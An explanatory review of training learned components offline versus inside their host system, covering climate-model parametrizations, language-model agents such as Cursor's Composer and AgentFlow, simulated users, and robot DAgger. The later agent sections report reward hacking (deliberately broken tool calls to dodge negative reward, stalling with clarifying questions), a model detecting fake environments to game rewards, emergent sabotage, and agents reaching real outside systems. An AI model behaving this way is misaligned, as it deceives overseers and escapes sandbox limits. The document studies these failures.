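The usual form of isolated training for these components compares single outputs with the right answers. Frezat, Le Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *A posteriori learning for quasi-geostrophic turbulence parametrization*, compare this with training on whole stretches of simulation. Let $x^*_s$ be a state from an accurate reference simulation, $R_s$ the right output for that state, and $M_\theta$ the component, whose weights are $\theta$. In slightly simplified notation, the single-step loss over $S$ examples is

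$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left\| R_s - M_\theta(x^*_s)\right\|^2 .$$

The component gets a correct input every time, so it never has to deal with the results of its own errors.

For the multi-step loss, let $f_\theta$ be one step of the host with the component inside it. The simulation starts from a correct state, $x_0 = x^*_0$, and then runs by itself for $N$ steps, with $x_n = f_\theta(x_{n-1})$. The loss is the average distance from the reference:

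$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\| x^*_n - x_n\right\|^2 .$$

A component with a small error after one step can be far off after many. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and the true process multiplies it by 0.98 at each step, but the component has learned to multiply it by 1.02. After one step, the component's error is 4% of the starting value, which might look acceptable. After 100 steps, the true value is $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$, while the component's is $1.02^{100} \approx 7.2$.

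A component that multiplies by 0.94 is also off by 0.04, so it has the same single-step loss as the one that multiplies by 1.02. After 100 steps, though, its value is about 0.002, and its squared error is roughly 3,000 times smaller. It makes the quantity die away too quickly, while the other component makes it grow without limit. A multi-step loss is therefore much lower for the component that stays bounded.

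The multi-step loss is harder to minimize. Training needs to know how a small change in the weights would change the loss, and a change in the weights affects the state at step $n$ in two ways:

$$\frac{dx_n}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx_{n-1}}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta}.$$

The last term is the direct effect of the weights at this step. The product before it is the effect of everything the component did earlier, which reaches step $n$ through the host. Calculating that product requires $\partial f_\theta/\partial x$, the derivative of the whole coupled step, including the host's own equations. A host is *differentiable* if software can calculate these derivatives for it.

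Many host systems are not differentiable. Frezat and colleagues say that most large climate simulations are written in programming languages that can't calculate derivatives automatically. *NORi* (2025), which trains a component for the upper ocean, raises the same problem with needing the entire climate model to be differentiable.

Memory is another obstacle. The standard method works backward from the end of the simulation and needs the intermediate states, so its memory use grows in proportion to $N$. Engineers can cut the simulation into short windows and ignore effects that pass between them, but this biases the result. In *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models*, González-Zamora, Tandeo and colleagues (2026) keep the connections between windows and approximate the derivatives inside them. In one version, they calculate the exact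 derivative only at the middle of each window and reuse it for the neighbouring steps. On three systems, ranging from a very simple model to a layered ocean model, their approximations reduced peak memory by up to a factor of ten and running time by up to a factor of four, with comparable accuracy. The host must still be differentiable at the chosen points.

There are substitutes for a differentiable host. Frezat and colleagues suggest training a second network to imitate the host and taking derivatives through that network, though any error in the imitation would affect the training. Weather centres can sometimes use the programs they already have for computing derivatives when fitting forecasts to observations. An earlier proposal avoided derivatives of the host altogether.

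### How coupled training developed

*Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (Rasp, 2019) addresses a problem from Rasp's own earlier work. A neural network that he and others had trained in isolation gave good results inside a climate model, but small changes to its training data or inputs led to unpredictable crashes. He proposed running a detailed simulation alongside the coarse climate model that contains the network. A constant *nudge* pulls the detailed simulation towards whatever state the network has produced, and the simulation then provides the right answer for that state.

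This closely resembles Ross and colleagues' DAgger, with the detailed simulation as the demonstrator. The network learns in states that it helped to create, but still from single steps, so nobody has to differentiate the host. However, the detailed simulation, which needs a lot of computation, has to run throughout this stage of training. The nudge also needs careful tuning. If it is too strong, the detailed simulation may behave unrealistically, and if it is too weak, the two simulations drift apart and the detailed simulation's answers become meaningless.

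Rasp tried this on Lorenz 96, a toy model of the atmosphere with 36 slow variables, each linked to ten fast ones. The component estimated the effect of the fast variables on the slow ones. He first trained it on data from a version of the model with the wrong settings, and coupled training then moved it close to the correct relationship. But Rasp says isolated training on the correct data is already stable in Lorenz 96 and has no major biases. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm works, but it couldn't show that it prevents crashes.

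Frezat and colleagues provide much better evidence on that point. They simulated a rotating two-dimensional fluid, a simplified version of large-scale flow in the ocean and atmosphere. The reference simulation used a grid of 2,048 by 2,048 points, and the coarse host simulation used 128 by 128. The component had to supply the effect of swirls too small for the coarse grid to represent. This is difficult because small swirls can feed energy back to larger ones, which easily makes a simulation unstable.

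They trained the same ten-layer network with each loss on the same ten simulations, using 25 steps for the multi-step loss. Then they tested both versions on five new simulations of each of three flows. The table shows the correlation between the component's outputs and the right answers (higher is better). It also shows the error in how the running simulation moves *enstrophy*, a measure of the strength of its swirls, between large and small scales (lower is better).

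| Flow | Correlation, single-step training | Correlation, multi-step training | Error in the running simulation, single-step training | Error in the running simulation, multi-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Driven by wind | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Driven by wind, with the effect of a planet's curvature | 0.82 | 0.48 | 8.73 | 0.30 |

In both wind-driven flows, the version with much worse individual outputs produced a much better simulation. In the last flow, the single-step version made the simulation blow up, while the multi-step version stayed stable for 18,000 steps after training on stretches of only 25 steps.

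The mismatch is even clearer with the Leith model, a conventional formula for the small swirls. In the first wind-driven flow, its outputs had a correlation of only 0.08 with the right answers, but its error in the running simulation was 0.16, less than half that of the network trained on single steps. The formula removes energy from the simulation, so the simulation stays stable even when the details are wrong.

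These figures come from data that Frezat and colleagues filtered with a sharp cutoff, which removed all small-scale detail. When they used a smoother filter, the single-step version's error in the last flow fell from 8.73 to 0.26. Multi-step training still did better, at 0.05, but whether isolated training failed depended heavily on how the data were prepared.

Coupled training took more computation per pass through the data because the host had to run, although it needed only five passes instead of 30. Early in training, the network's errors could make the simulation unstable, so Frezat and colleagues started with short stretches of simulation, lengthened them gradually and discarded any that became unstable.

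It's not clear how long the stretches need to be. In *A posteriori learning of quasi-geostrophic turbulence parametrization* (2021), components trained through 1, 5 and 30 steps of the host all remained stable, while the one trained in isolation diverged. Including the host in training may therefore matter more for stability than how many steps it runs. *Online learning of subgrid-scale models for quasi-geostrophic turbulence in planetary interiors* (2025) also reports that isolated training led to unstable simulations every time.

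*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) extended coupled training from simplified fluids to NeuralGCM, a model of the global atmosphere. According to Lin and colleagues, its training penalized errors in how variation is spread across large and small scales, among other errors, to stop errors from building up over time. González-Zamora and colleagues count NeuralGCM among the realistic applications of coupled training, but suggest that memory requirements may help explain why such work has used fairly coarse resolutions.

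### Where isolated training held up

Results since 2022 suggest that a component like this does not always have to train inside its host, although by 2022 it was reasonable to conclude that it did.

The best evidence comes from Lin and colleagues' follow-up to a competition that used the ClimSim dataset. The data come from a climate model with a small, accurate but slow cloud simulation inside each column. Using only stored data, the teams had to predict the cloud simulation's output from its input. Lin and colleagues then took one network design from each of the five winning teams and an earlier design called U-Net. They trained each design in five ways, with three random starting points for each way, and ran all 90 resulting networks inside the climate model. The longest runs lasted five simulated years, or about 131,000 steps of 20 minutes.

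Most of these simulations were stable, even though none of the networks had been trained in the loop. With the standard training setup, five of the six designs ran without drifting from the reference. For each main variable, at least one network beat the best earlier result (by about 11% for temperature), but no network did so for all of them.

But the scores on stored data were a poor guide to which networks would work inside the climate model. A design called Squeezeformer had the best scores on stored data. Lin and colleagues then gave the networks more inputs, such as the recent history of each column, which improved every design's scores. With the extra inputs, Squeezeformer crashed within ten simulated days inside the climate model. Another design, ConvNeXt, had drifted badly with the standard inputs, but with the extra ones it had the lowest temperature error of the six. In one setup,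 three networks differed only in their random starting point, and one of them crashed in the fourth simulated year.

Isolated training succeeded here, but some features of the experiment made it easier. The training data were about 70 million examples from the same climate model that later hosted the networks, with the same grid and climate. All the networks also had some knowledge of the host built in, through a physical rule from earlier work that splits cloud water into liquid and ice according to temperature. That work had found that the rule greatly reduced errors in the running model.

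In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran stable simulations lasting a decade in the ICON climate model with a learned cloud component. They say that good performance on stored data was not enough, and that physical constraints and repeated testing in ICON were essential. The component has not yet reduced ICON's average biases.

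Wu and Lele (2025), in *Addressing A Posteriori Performance Degradation in Neural Network Subgrid Stress Models*, improved isolated training for turbulence with two changes. They prepared the training data with two different filters instead of one, which made the networks more reliable in two separate fluid simulators. They also removed some of the more complicated inputs. With both changes, scores on stored data better predicted performance in the simulators. Lin and colleagues similarly found that extra inputs to Squeezeformer helped on stored data but hurt performance in the host. A plausible explanation is that a network can use extra inputs to pick up patterns that hold only in the reference data.

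Engineers can therefore train in isolation and use the host only to choose between versions. *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) describes a packaged copy of the ClimSim climate model that makes this fairly easy, because researchers can insert a network with few changes. Testing versions in the host takes much less work than making the host differentiable, and it would have caught the Squeezeformer failure almost immediately. Such tests take more resources on a physical robot, but comparing five finished versions requires far fewer runs than training one.

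### When coupled training doesn't carry over

Training in the loop can also make a component worse. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Farchi and colleagues added a neural network to a physics-based forecast model to correct its errors. They first trained the network in isolation on several years of stored adjustments that the forecasting system had made as new observations came in. In forecasts for 2025, a year not in any of the training data, the network reduced errors by up to about 4%. The benefit was greatest after one or two days and then faded.

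They then continued the training with the forecast model in the loop, going through ten months of observations from 2024 in order and updating the network after each period. In the best of three versions, forecasts made along the way had errors more than 10% lower on one measure, up to three days ahead. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because this version had used observations from after the start of each forecast. The network had worked reasonably well after isolated training, but when Farchi and colleagues tested the three versions on data from 2025, all of them had become steadily worse as the continued training went on.

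Farchi and colleagues attribute this partly to the order of the data. A weather model's errors vary with the season and the type of weather, so a network that learns from one period after another keeps adjusting to recent conditions. They instead picked periods from the year at random and averaged the updates from a batch of several periods. They report that networks trained this way consistently improved forecasts on new data, and that larger batches made training faster and more reliable.

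An arm at the packing bench that updates after every order in December may likewise become good at packing Christmas presents and worse at everything else. Retraining on a random mixture of the whole year's recordings would reduce this risk.

A component may also have to work in conditions that its training didn't cover. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) points out that ClimSim contains only one unchanging climate, so good results on it don't show how well a network would do in a warmer one. Coupled training doesn't solve this, as Rasp acknowledges, because the network still learns only from states that occur during training. *No Epoch Like the Present* offers a simple check. Training a network on the cooler season and testing it on the warmer one can indicate how well it would handle climate change, as long as the warming signal is strong enough. A warehouse could do something similar by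 holding back one type of product from training.

### Making the choice

The choice depends mostly on how strongly the component's errors affect its later inputs, how much harm an error does in the live system, how accurate the replica is, and whether the host will change.

| What to find out | Favors a fixed dataset | Favors a replica | Favors the live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong is the feedback? | Errors fade quickly while the component is in control | Errors persist or grow, and do the same in the replica | Errors persist or grow in ways the replica doesn't reproduce |
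| What does an error cost? | A lot, and existing data cover the dangerous cases | A lot, and the component has to learn from its own errors | Little, or safeguards limit the damage |
| How accurate is the replica? | There is no useful replica, but the data are varied and match the host | An action has nearly the same consequences as in the host | It leaves out something important, such as the way people react |
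| Will the host change? | Yes, in unknown ways, and data from several hosts are available | Yes, in ways that engineers can simulate beforehand | Slowly enough to retrain after each change |

The rows can favor different options. For an arm that packs glass, feedback may be strong, errors expensive and the simulator poor at predicting how cardboard bends. It then makes sense to change the situation before choosing. Engineers could train the arm at the real bench with dummy bottles of the same weight, or use measurements from the bench to improve the simulated cardboard. Either way, they would probably start with the recordings, because an arm that can already pack most cartons will waste less time in the loop. Rasp also began with isolated training, as did Farchi and colleagues.

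## Training a language-model agent in the setting where it will work

A *language-model agent* is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as web search or a command line and reading the result of each step before choosing the next. Its outputs therefore affect its later inputs, as the packing arm's do. But most of its host system is software, so engineers can copy much of it almost exactly, though they can't copy the user.

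### Training a planner while the rest of the agent runs

In *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same component both outside and inside its host system. Their agent, AgentFlow, answers questions using four modules, all built on the same fairly small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The *planner* reads the question, the list of tools and a shared memory of the work so far, then picks a sub-goal and a tool. The *executor* runs the tool, for example a Google search or a piece of Python code. The *verifier* decides whether the memory holds enough to answer the question. If not, the planner takes another turn; otherwise, the *generator* writes the answer.

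Only the planner's weights change during training. The method, Flow-GRPO, works like this:

1. The whole agent attempts the same question eight times with the current planner, taking at most three turns per attempt.
2. A separate model, GPT-4o, compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the others:

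$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

4. Every decision the planner made in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalizes the planner for moving far from the original model.
5. The updated planner then produces the next set of attempts, so the data stay on-policy.

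If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt then gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each failed one gets about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the question provides no reward signal.

This is a crude way to assign credit, because a sensible search in a failed attempt counts against the planner. It works if sensible searches are more common in successful attempts than in failed ones. Li and colleagues prove that, under some standard assumptions, optimizing whole attempts this way is equivalent to optimizing the planner's separate decisions, averaged over the situations the planner itself reaches.

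They compared four planners and left the other modules unchanged. The table shows average accuracy on six test sets and accuracy on one of them, a number puzzle called Game of 24.

| Planner | Average | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without further training | 38.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o without further training | 44.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after imitating GPT-4o's recorded attempts | 19.5% | 7.0% |
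| Qwen2.5-7B after training inside the running agent | 55.7% | 53.0% |

Training the planner in the running agent raised the score by 17.2 points, while offline imitation lowered it by 19.0. But the two methods also used different training signals. The offline planner learned to reproduce another model's attempts word for word, while the other planner learned from its own attempts and a reward for correct answers. Training a planner on a stored set of its own successful attempts would have been a cleaner test. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the 36-point difference comes from the live setting.

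It's also surprising that imitation did so much harm. Li and colleagues say that copying individual words doesn't teach a planner to respond to its tools or recover from its own errors, which fits Ross and Bagnell's analysis of how errors add up. Foster and colleagues' results are more optimistic, but they assume that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. A small model may not be able to represent GPT-4o's, so the collapse may come partly from imitating a much larger model.

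The comparison with GPT-4o is probably better evidence for training the planner inside the system. Replacing the small planner with GPT-4o, a far more capable model, gained only 5.8 points, about a third of what the small planner gained from training. The trained planner had also learned which tools suit which questions. On a set of medical questions, training cut Google searches from 66.2% of its tool calls to 10.9% and raised Wikipedia searches from none to 59.8%. However, the small planner had practiced on search and mathematics questions in this system, while GPT-4o had not. GPT-4o also judged the answers in both training and testing, so the planner may have partly learned which answers GPT-4o accepts.

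AgentFlow's planner trained in a live software system, with real search tools and the modules it would later depend on. However, the questions came from datasets, and nobody replied to its answers or asked for something else.

### Copying the product but not its users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its own coding agent, Composer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in a close replica of the finished product. The model practiced in the same harness as the deployed version, and each practice session had its own virtual machine. Some tools, such as a search of the codebase by meaning, depend on Cursor's servers, so the company ran a second copy of those servers for training. It also made a few deliberate changes, such as checking the model's tool calls more strictly than the product does, to encourage precision.

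Composer 2 started from an open model, Kimi K2.5. On CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scores 36.0 and Composer 2 scores 61.3. This gain can't be attributed to the replica alone, because Composer 2 also had extra pretraining on code and Cursor doesn't report a version trained in a different harness.

The public tests suggest that the harness matters a lot. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which asks models to fix software problems in several programming languages, Composer 2 scores 73.7 in Cursor's harness and Kimi K2.5 scores 65.1. But Kimi K2.5's developers report 73.0 in their own setup, almost the same as Composer 2's score. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Composer 2 keeps a larger lead, scoring 61.7 against the 50.8 reported by Kimi's developers. The setups may differ in other ways too, but part of what Composer 2 learned could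 be how to work well in Cursor's harness, which would be more useful to Cursor's customers than to anyone else.

Even a close replica can contain signs that it isn't the real system. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview on an investor's website, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model sometimes recognizes a fake environment and tries tricks there to get a higher reward. His account is anecdotal, with no figures or examples, but it is plausible. If practice sessions have an unusual network setting, a model can learn one behavior for inputs with that setting and another for inputs without it. The roadside detector that relied on a game engine's texture had a similar problem. A test in the same replica wouldn't reveal how the model behaves without the sign, because the sign would still be there. Cursor removed at least one possible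 sign by filtering the machines' internet traffic without the usual visible proxy settings.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post on Cursor's website, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the hardest part of building a realistic replica is modeling the user. Usually, a second language model plays the user.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how well language models simulate human users. They had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. They compared these people with 31 language models playing the same customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave complete information early and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

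Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of realism into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0, while separate groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulator reacted to errors much as people do (87.6, against 93.5 for people), but its style of communication was very different (45.1, against 87.4). On tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rate with this simulator differed from its rate with people by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with about 8 points between groups of people. The simulator was therefore better at predicting whether an agent would succeed than one would expect from its overall score.

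Simulated users may be a worse source of rewards. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did. Inflated ratings alone wouldn't much affect a method like Flow-GRPO, which subtracts the average. It would be a bigger problem if a simulated user gave a clumsy conversation and a smooth one the same high rating, because the agent couldn't learn from the difference between them.

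The direction of the error can also vary. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench's shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

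These two studies used simulated users to test agents, not to train them. An agent that practices only with patient, well-organized customers will probably do worse with confused ones, but neither study measured this. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study were crowd workers acting out instructions, and real customers with cancelled flights may be harder to deal with.

### A new version every five hours

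Cursor also trains Composer on its interactions with real users, which Jackson and colleagues call *real-time RL*. The company deploys a version of the model and records how people respond to its work. It collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs the new version on CursorBench and other tests, and deploys it if no result is much worse than before. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can replace the model several times a day.

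The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Suppose Monday morning's update stops the model from rewriting whole files when a user asked for a small change. Sunday's conversations are still full of complaints about rewriting, and training on them again on Monday afternoon could make the model avoid rewriting files even when it should. Jackson and colleagues say that off-policy data would increase the risk of this kind of overcorrection. Sunday's conversations also can't contain mistakes introduced by Monday's update.

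Real users provide a weaker signal than a replica in one respect. AgentFlow could attempt each question eight times and compare the results, but a user usually asks once and sees one answer. If she is unhappy with it, the model may have done badly, or the task may have been too hard for any model. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and requires large batches. In the interview, Cassano says the model already has to be good, because otherwise people won't use it and it will get no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches the model basic skills in the replica first, then improves it with live training.

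Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which different users received different versions of the model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, published without error bars, the number of users or the length of the test. The company also doesn't say whether the percentages are relative. If they are, 100 dissatisfied follow-ups would become about 97. The measures may be close to the signals the model trained on. The company reports no comparison with a version that spent the same effort on more practice in the replica. The figures are therefore some evidence that live training can slightly improve a model that is already good, but they don't show that it is better than further simulated training.

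Real users can also show developers which situations matter. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) describes a model that imitates a computer's screen. The model trained for two months on scripted mouse and keyboard actions, and then on 14 days of recordings from people who tried it online. The paper reports that it improved substantially at things those people often did, such as using the Firefox browser, but the evidence is a set of selected examples.

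### Do real users expose reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from real-time RL.

In the first, Cursor threw away examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. Some simple arithmetic shows the incentive. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If the model's chance of success is $p$, an honest attempt earns on average

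$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is less than 0 whenever $p$ is below one half. On those tasks, a broken call pays better than trying. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the code it wrote, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. This behavior is harder to fix, because some requests are ambiguous and a good assistant should ask about them. Cursor noticed that the model was editing code less and less often, and changed the reward until the rate stabilized.

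Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such hacks more likely but also harder to get away with. They say that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas a hack in live use draws complaints from users who want their work done, and these complaints serve as bug reports.

A user has goals of her own that don't depend on how Cursor calculates rewards, so she can object to behavior that the reward favors. But she can object only to what she notices. A user who gets a clarifying question sees only that question, which may be sensible, and can't see that the model now asks them far more often across all its users. Jackson and colleagues report that the company's monitoring caught this, and they don't mention user complaints. Even if users had complained about the broken tool calls, it might not have helped, because Cursor was discarding those examples.

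The problem gets worse when the damage appears late. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw in that edit might stay hidden for months. Meanwhile the user keeps the code, so the hack counts as a success. Training on users' reactions discourages only the shortcuts that users notice, so it could select for hacks that are hard to see.

Jackson and colleagues also say that climbing the reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That is true, but reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture it. Training in a replica can also reveal more hacks than they suggest. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor saw the model begin to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal, and sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. Monitoring the model's behavior exposed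 hacks in both settings.

Any protection users give depends on their being present. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users checking in every few hours or less. They think this feedback will be clearer because the user will judge a finished result, but she will also see fewer of the steps that led to it. An agent without any user would lose this check and would often read its own text instead of a user's.

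### Live and simulated web search

Developers of agents that search the web have a similar choice between training on the live web and training on a fixed collection of documents. *DeepResearcher* (2025) argues for the live web, because a fixed collection goes out of date and covers too little for an agent to learn how to handle real search results. However, live searches cost money, take time and can return different results for the same query.

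ZeroSearch replaces the search engine with a language model that simulates one, and gradually makes the simulated documents worse so that the agent has to cope with poor results (*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, 2025). *SearchGym* (2026) instead builds an artificial collection of documents about facts that the model can't have seen in pretraining, so the agent has to search because it can't answer from memory.

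A badly designed replica can reward the wrong skill. If the documents needed for a question are missing, the model may still earn the reward by guessing from memory, and training then encourages guessing. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found that the search environment affected final performance more than the learning algorithm or the rest of the training procedure. All of its experiments used local collections, so it doesn't show whether the live web would have been better.

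*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compares two models trained with identical settings, except that one searched a local copy of Wikipedia and the other used live Google results. The model trained with live search was 1.88% more accurate on average over five test sets, but local training was about 13 times faster. For most purposes, the faster training would be worth the loss in accuracy. But both models made only one pass through the training data, and longer training might change the difference in accuracy.

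In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), simulated search came out ahead. On WideSearch, a test that asks for long lists of facts, the agent that trained in simulation scored 50.3% and the agent that trained with a live search engine scored 45.6%. (The score combines how many of the correct items an agent finds with how many of its listed items are correct.)

Before training, the agent opened about 2.5 full web pages per task. Simulated training raised this to 4.0, while live training lowered it to 1.5. The simulated search summaries were designed to leave out details, so the agent had to open pages to find them. Real summaries often contained enough information, so the agent trained live learned to skip the pages. Opening more pages helped on this test, but it could waste time on simple questions.

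An unrealistic replica can therefore still be useful for training if its inaccuracies make the agent practice a skill it will need. Engineers presumably have to know in advance which skill that is. Training on the live web doesn't require this knowledge, but it also won't correct a habit like skipping pages if that habit usually works.

### Moving the agent to another harness

An agent that has learned to work well in one harness may do worse in another. The tools may have different names, for instance, or the harness may shorten the record of earlier steps differently. *Orchard* (2026) reports that the large model Qwen3.5-397B sometimes called tools that didn't exist in the harness it was working in.

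In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with many variations of one harness. They made three versions of each of its five parts (instructions, tools, feedback, memory management and working procedure), which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations. Some models trained in a single combination and others in 18, chosen so that every pair of versions appeared equally often. They then tested the models in 18 other combinations and in Claude Code, a separate commercial harness that none of the models had trained in. The table gives average success rates over three sets of office and computer tasks for models of two sizes trained with the GRPO method.

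| Training | Smaller model, new combinations | Smaller model, Claude Code | Larger model, new combinations | Larger model, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 24.5% | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| One combination | 31.1% | 28.6% | 39.1% | 35.4% |
| 18 combinations | 40.9% | 37.2% | 44.4% | 41.2% |

After training in one combination, the smaller model gained almost 12 points in the related harnesses but only 4 in Claude Code. On one of the three sets of tasks, it scored slightly lower in Claude Code than before training. Models trained in 18 combinations kept much more of their improvement. *Harness-S* (2026) also reports that gains from a different training method carried over to Claude Code and another outside harness, though scores there stayed below those in the training harness.

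In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results from training with four harnesses. Their two methods raised the share of coding tasks solved in those harnesses by an estimated 0.48 and 0.77 percentage points, and neither produced a significant gain in a fifth harness. The choice of harness made a far larger difference, with 7.13 points between the best and the worst.

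This doesn't necessarily contradict Bai and colleagues' results. Le and colleagues trained mostly on a fixed set of recorded attempts at 183 tasks, while Bai and colleagues' models practiced on about 13,500 tasks and kept producing new attempts as they learned. Le and colleagues' model also solved few tasks in any harness, about 2% to 9% on average, so it had few successes to learn from. Replacing the recordings once during training had no clear benefit, so on-policy data may not be the main reason the results differ.

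Changing the harness can also affect token use more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. A company that checks only success rates after a switch could therefore miss a large increase in its costs.

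If the harness will stay the same, it makes sense to train in that harness, as Cursor does. If it will change, training in several different harnesses is probably worth the extra effort. Removing the human may itself change the harness, for example by eliminating a step that required human approval.

### Safety training and real access

Safe behavior may not carry over between settings either. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), the AI company Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat in coding environments from the company's real training. The model then also misbehaved in ways that nobody had trained, including attempts at sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it worked with tools over several steps. More varied safety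 training reduced the problem. The setup was partly artificial, since researchers had first given the model information about ways to cheat, but the result is a good reason not to treat safe answers in a chat as evidence of safe work with tools.

Developers therefore have to train and test for safety in settings where an agent can act, and the more realistic those settings are, the more harm a mistake could do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents being trained or tested had reached real outside systems, and both companies paused some of this work. Even a fully simulated setting needs real barriers between the agent and outside systems. When Cursor trained Composer 2, it sent all of the practice machines' internet traffic through a service that could block requests and remove sensitive information from them.

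## Learning from a robot that a human still supervises

A packing bench is harder to copy than an office agent's software, so robots do much of their practice on real hardware with a person standing by. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A person demonstrates the task, often by remote control, and engineers train a first version of the component to imitate her.
2. The robot runs this version on the real task while she watches.
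3. When the robot gets stuck or is about to fail, she takes over, fixes the problem and hands back control.
4. A computer records what the robot observed, which action it carried out at each step, and who chose that action.
5. Engineers retrain the component on the demonstrations and the new record, install the new version and return to step 2.

Methods differ in who decides when the human acts, which parts of the recorded data they use, and when the robot gets the updated component. Each choice affects which situations the component can learn from.

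### DAgger

Most of these methods descend from DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the method of Ross and colleagues. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy and $\hat\pi_i$ the learner's policy in round $i$. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ starts out empty, and each round works like this:

1. Run the task with a mixture of the two policies, $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step, the expert has control with probability $\beta_i$.
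2. Ask the expert for the right action in *every* situation that came up, including those in which the learner acted.
3. Add all these situations and answers to $\mathcal{D}$.
4. Train the next version, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, to imitate the expert on the whole of $\mathcal{D}$.

After the last round, the engineers keep the version that did best in validation. Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. After that, $\beta_i$ can shrink gradually or drop immediately to zero. With $\beta_i = 0$ at the packing bench, the operator would watch the arm push a bottle against the side of the carton. She would indicate what she would have done, but the arm would carry on with its own action.

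In DAgger's guarantee, $u$ is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts afterwards. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the lowest average error that any single policy available to the learner could achieve on the situations from all $N$ rounds. If $N$ is large enough, at least one version $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where the last term doesn't grow with the task's length $T$. As in the earlier bound for repairable mistakes, the loss grows linearly with $T$ if $u$ and $\epsilon_N$ stay small. The guarantee covers the learner acting alone, which is what a warehouse needs to know about before it sends the operator home.

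The proof requires the training loss to be strongly convex, or the training method to meet a similar requirement. Linear models can meet this condition, but deep neural networks generally don't. A single policy must also be able to imitate the expert well in both tidy and messy situations, or $\epsilon_N$ will be large. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, even with unlimited runs in each round.

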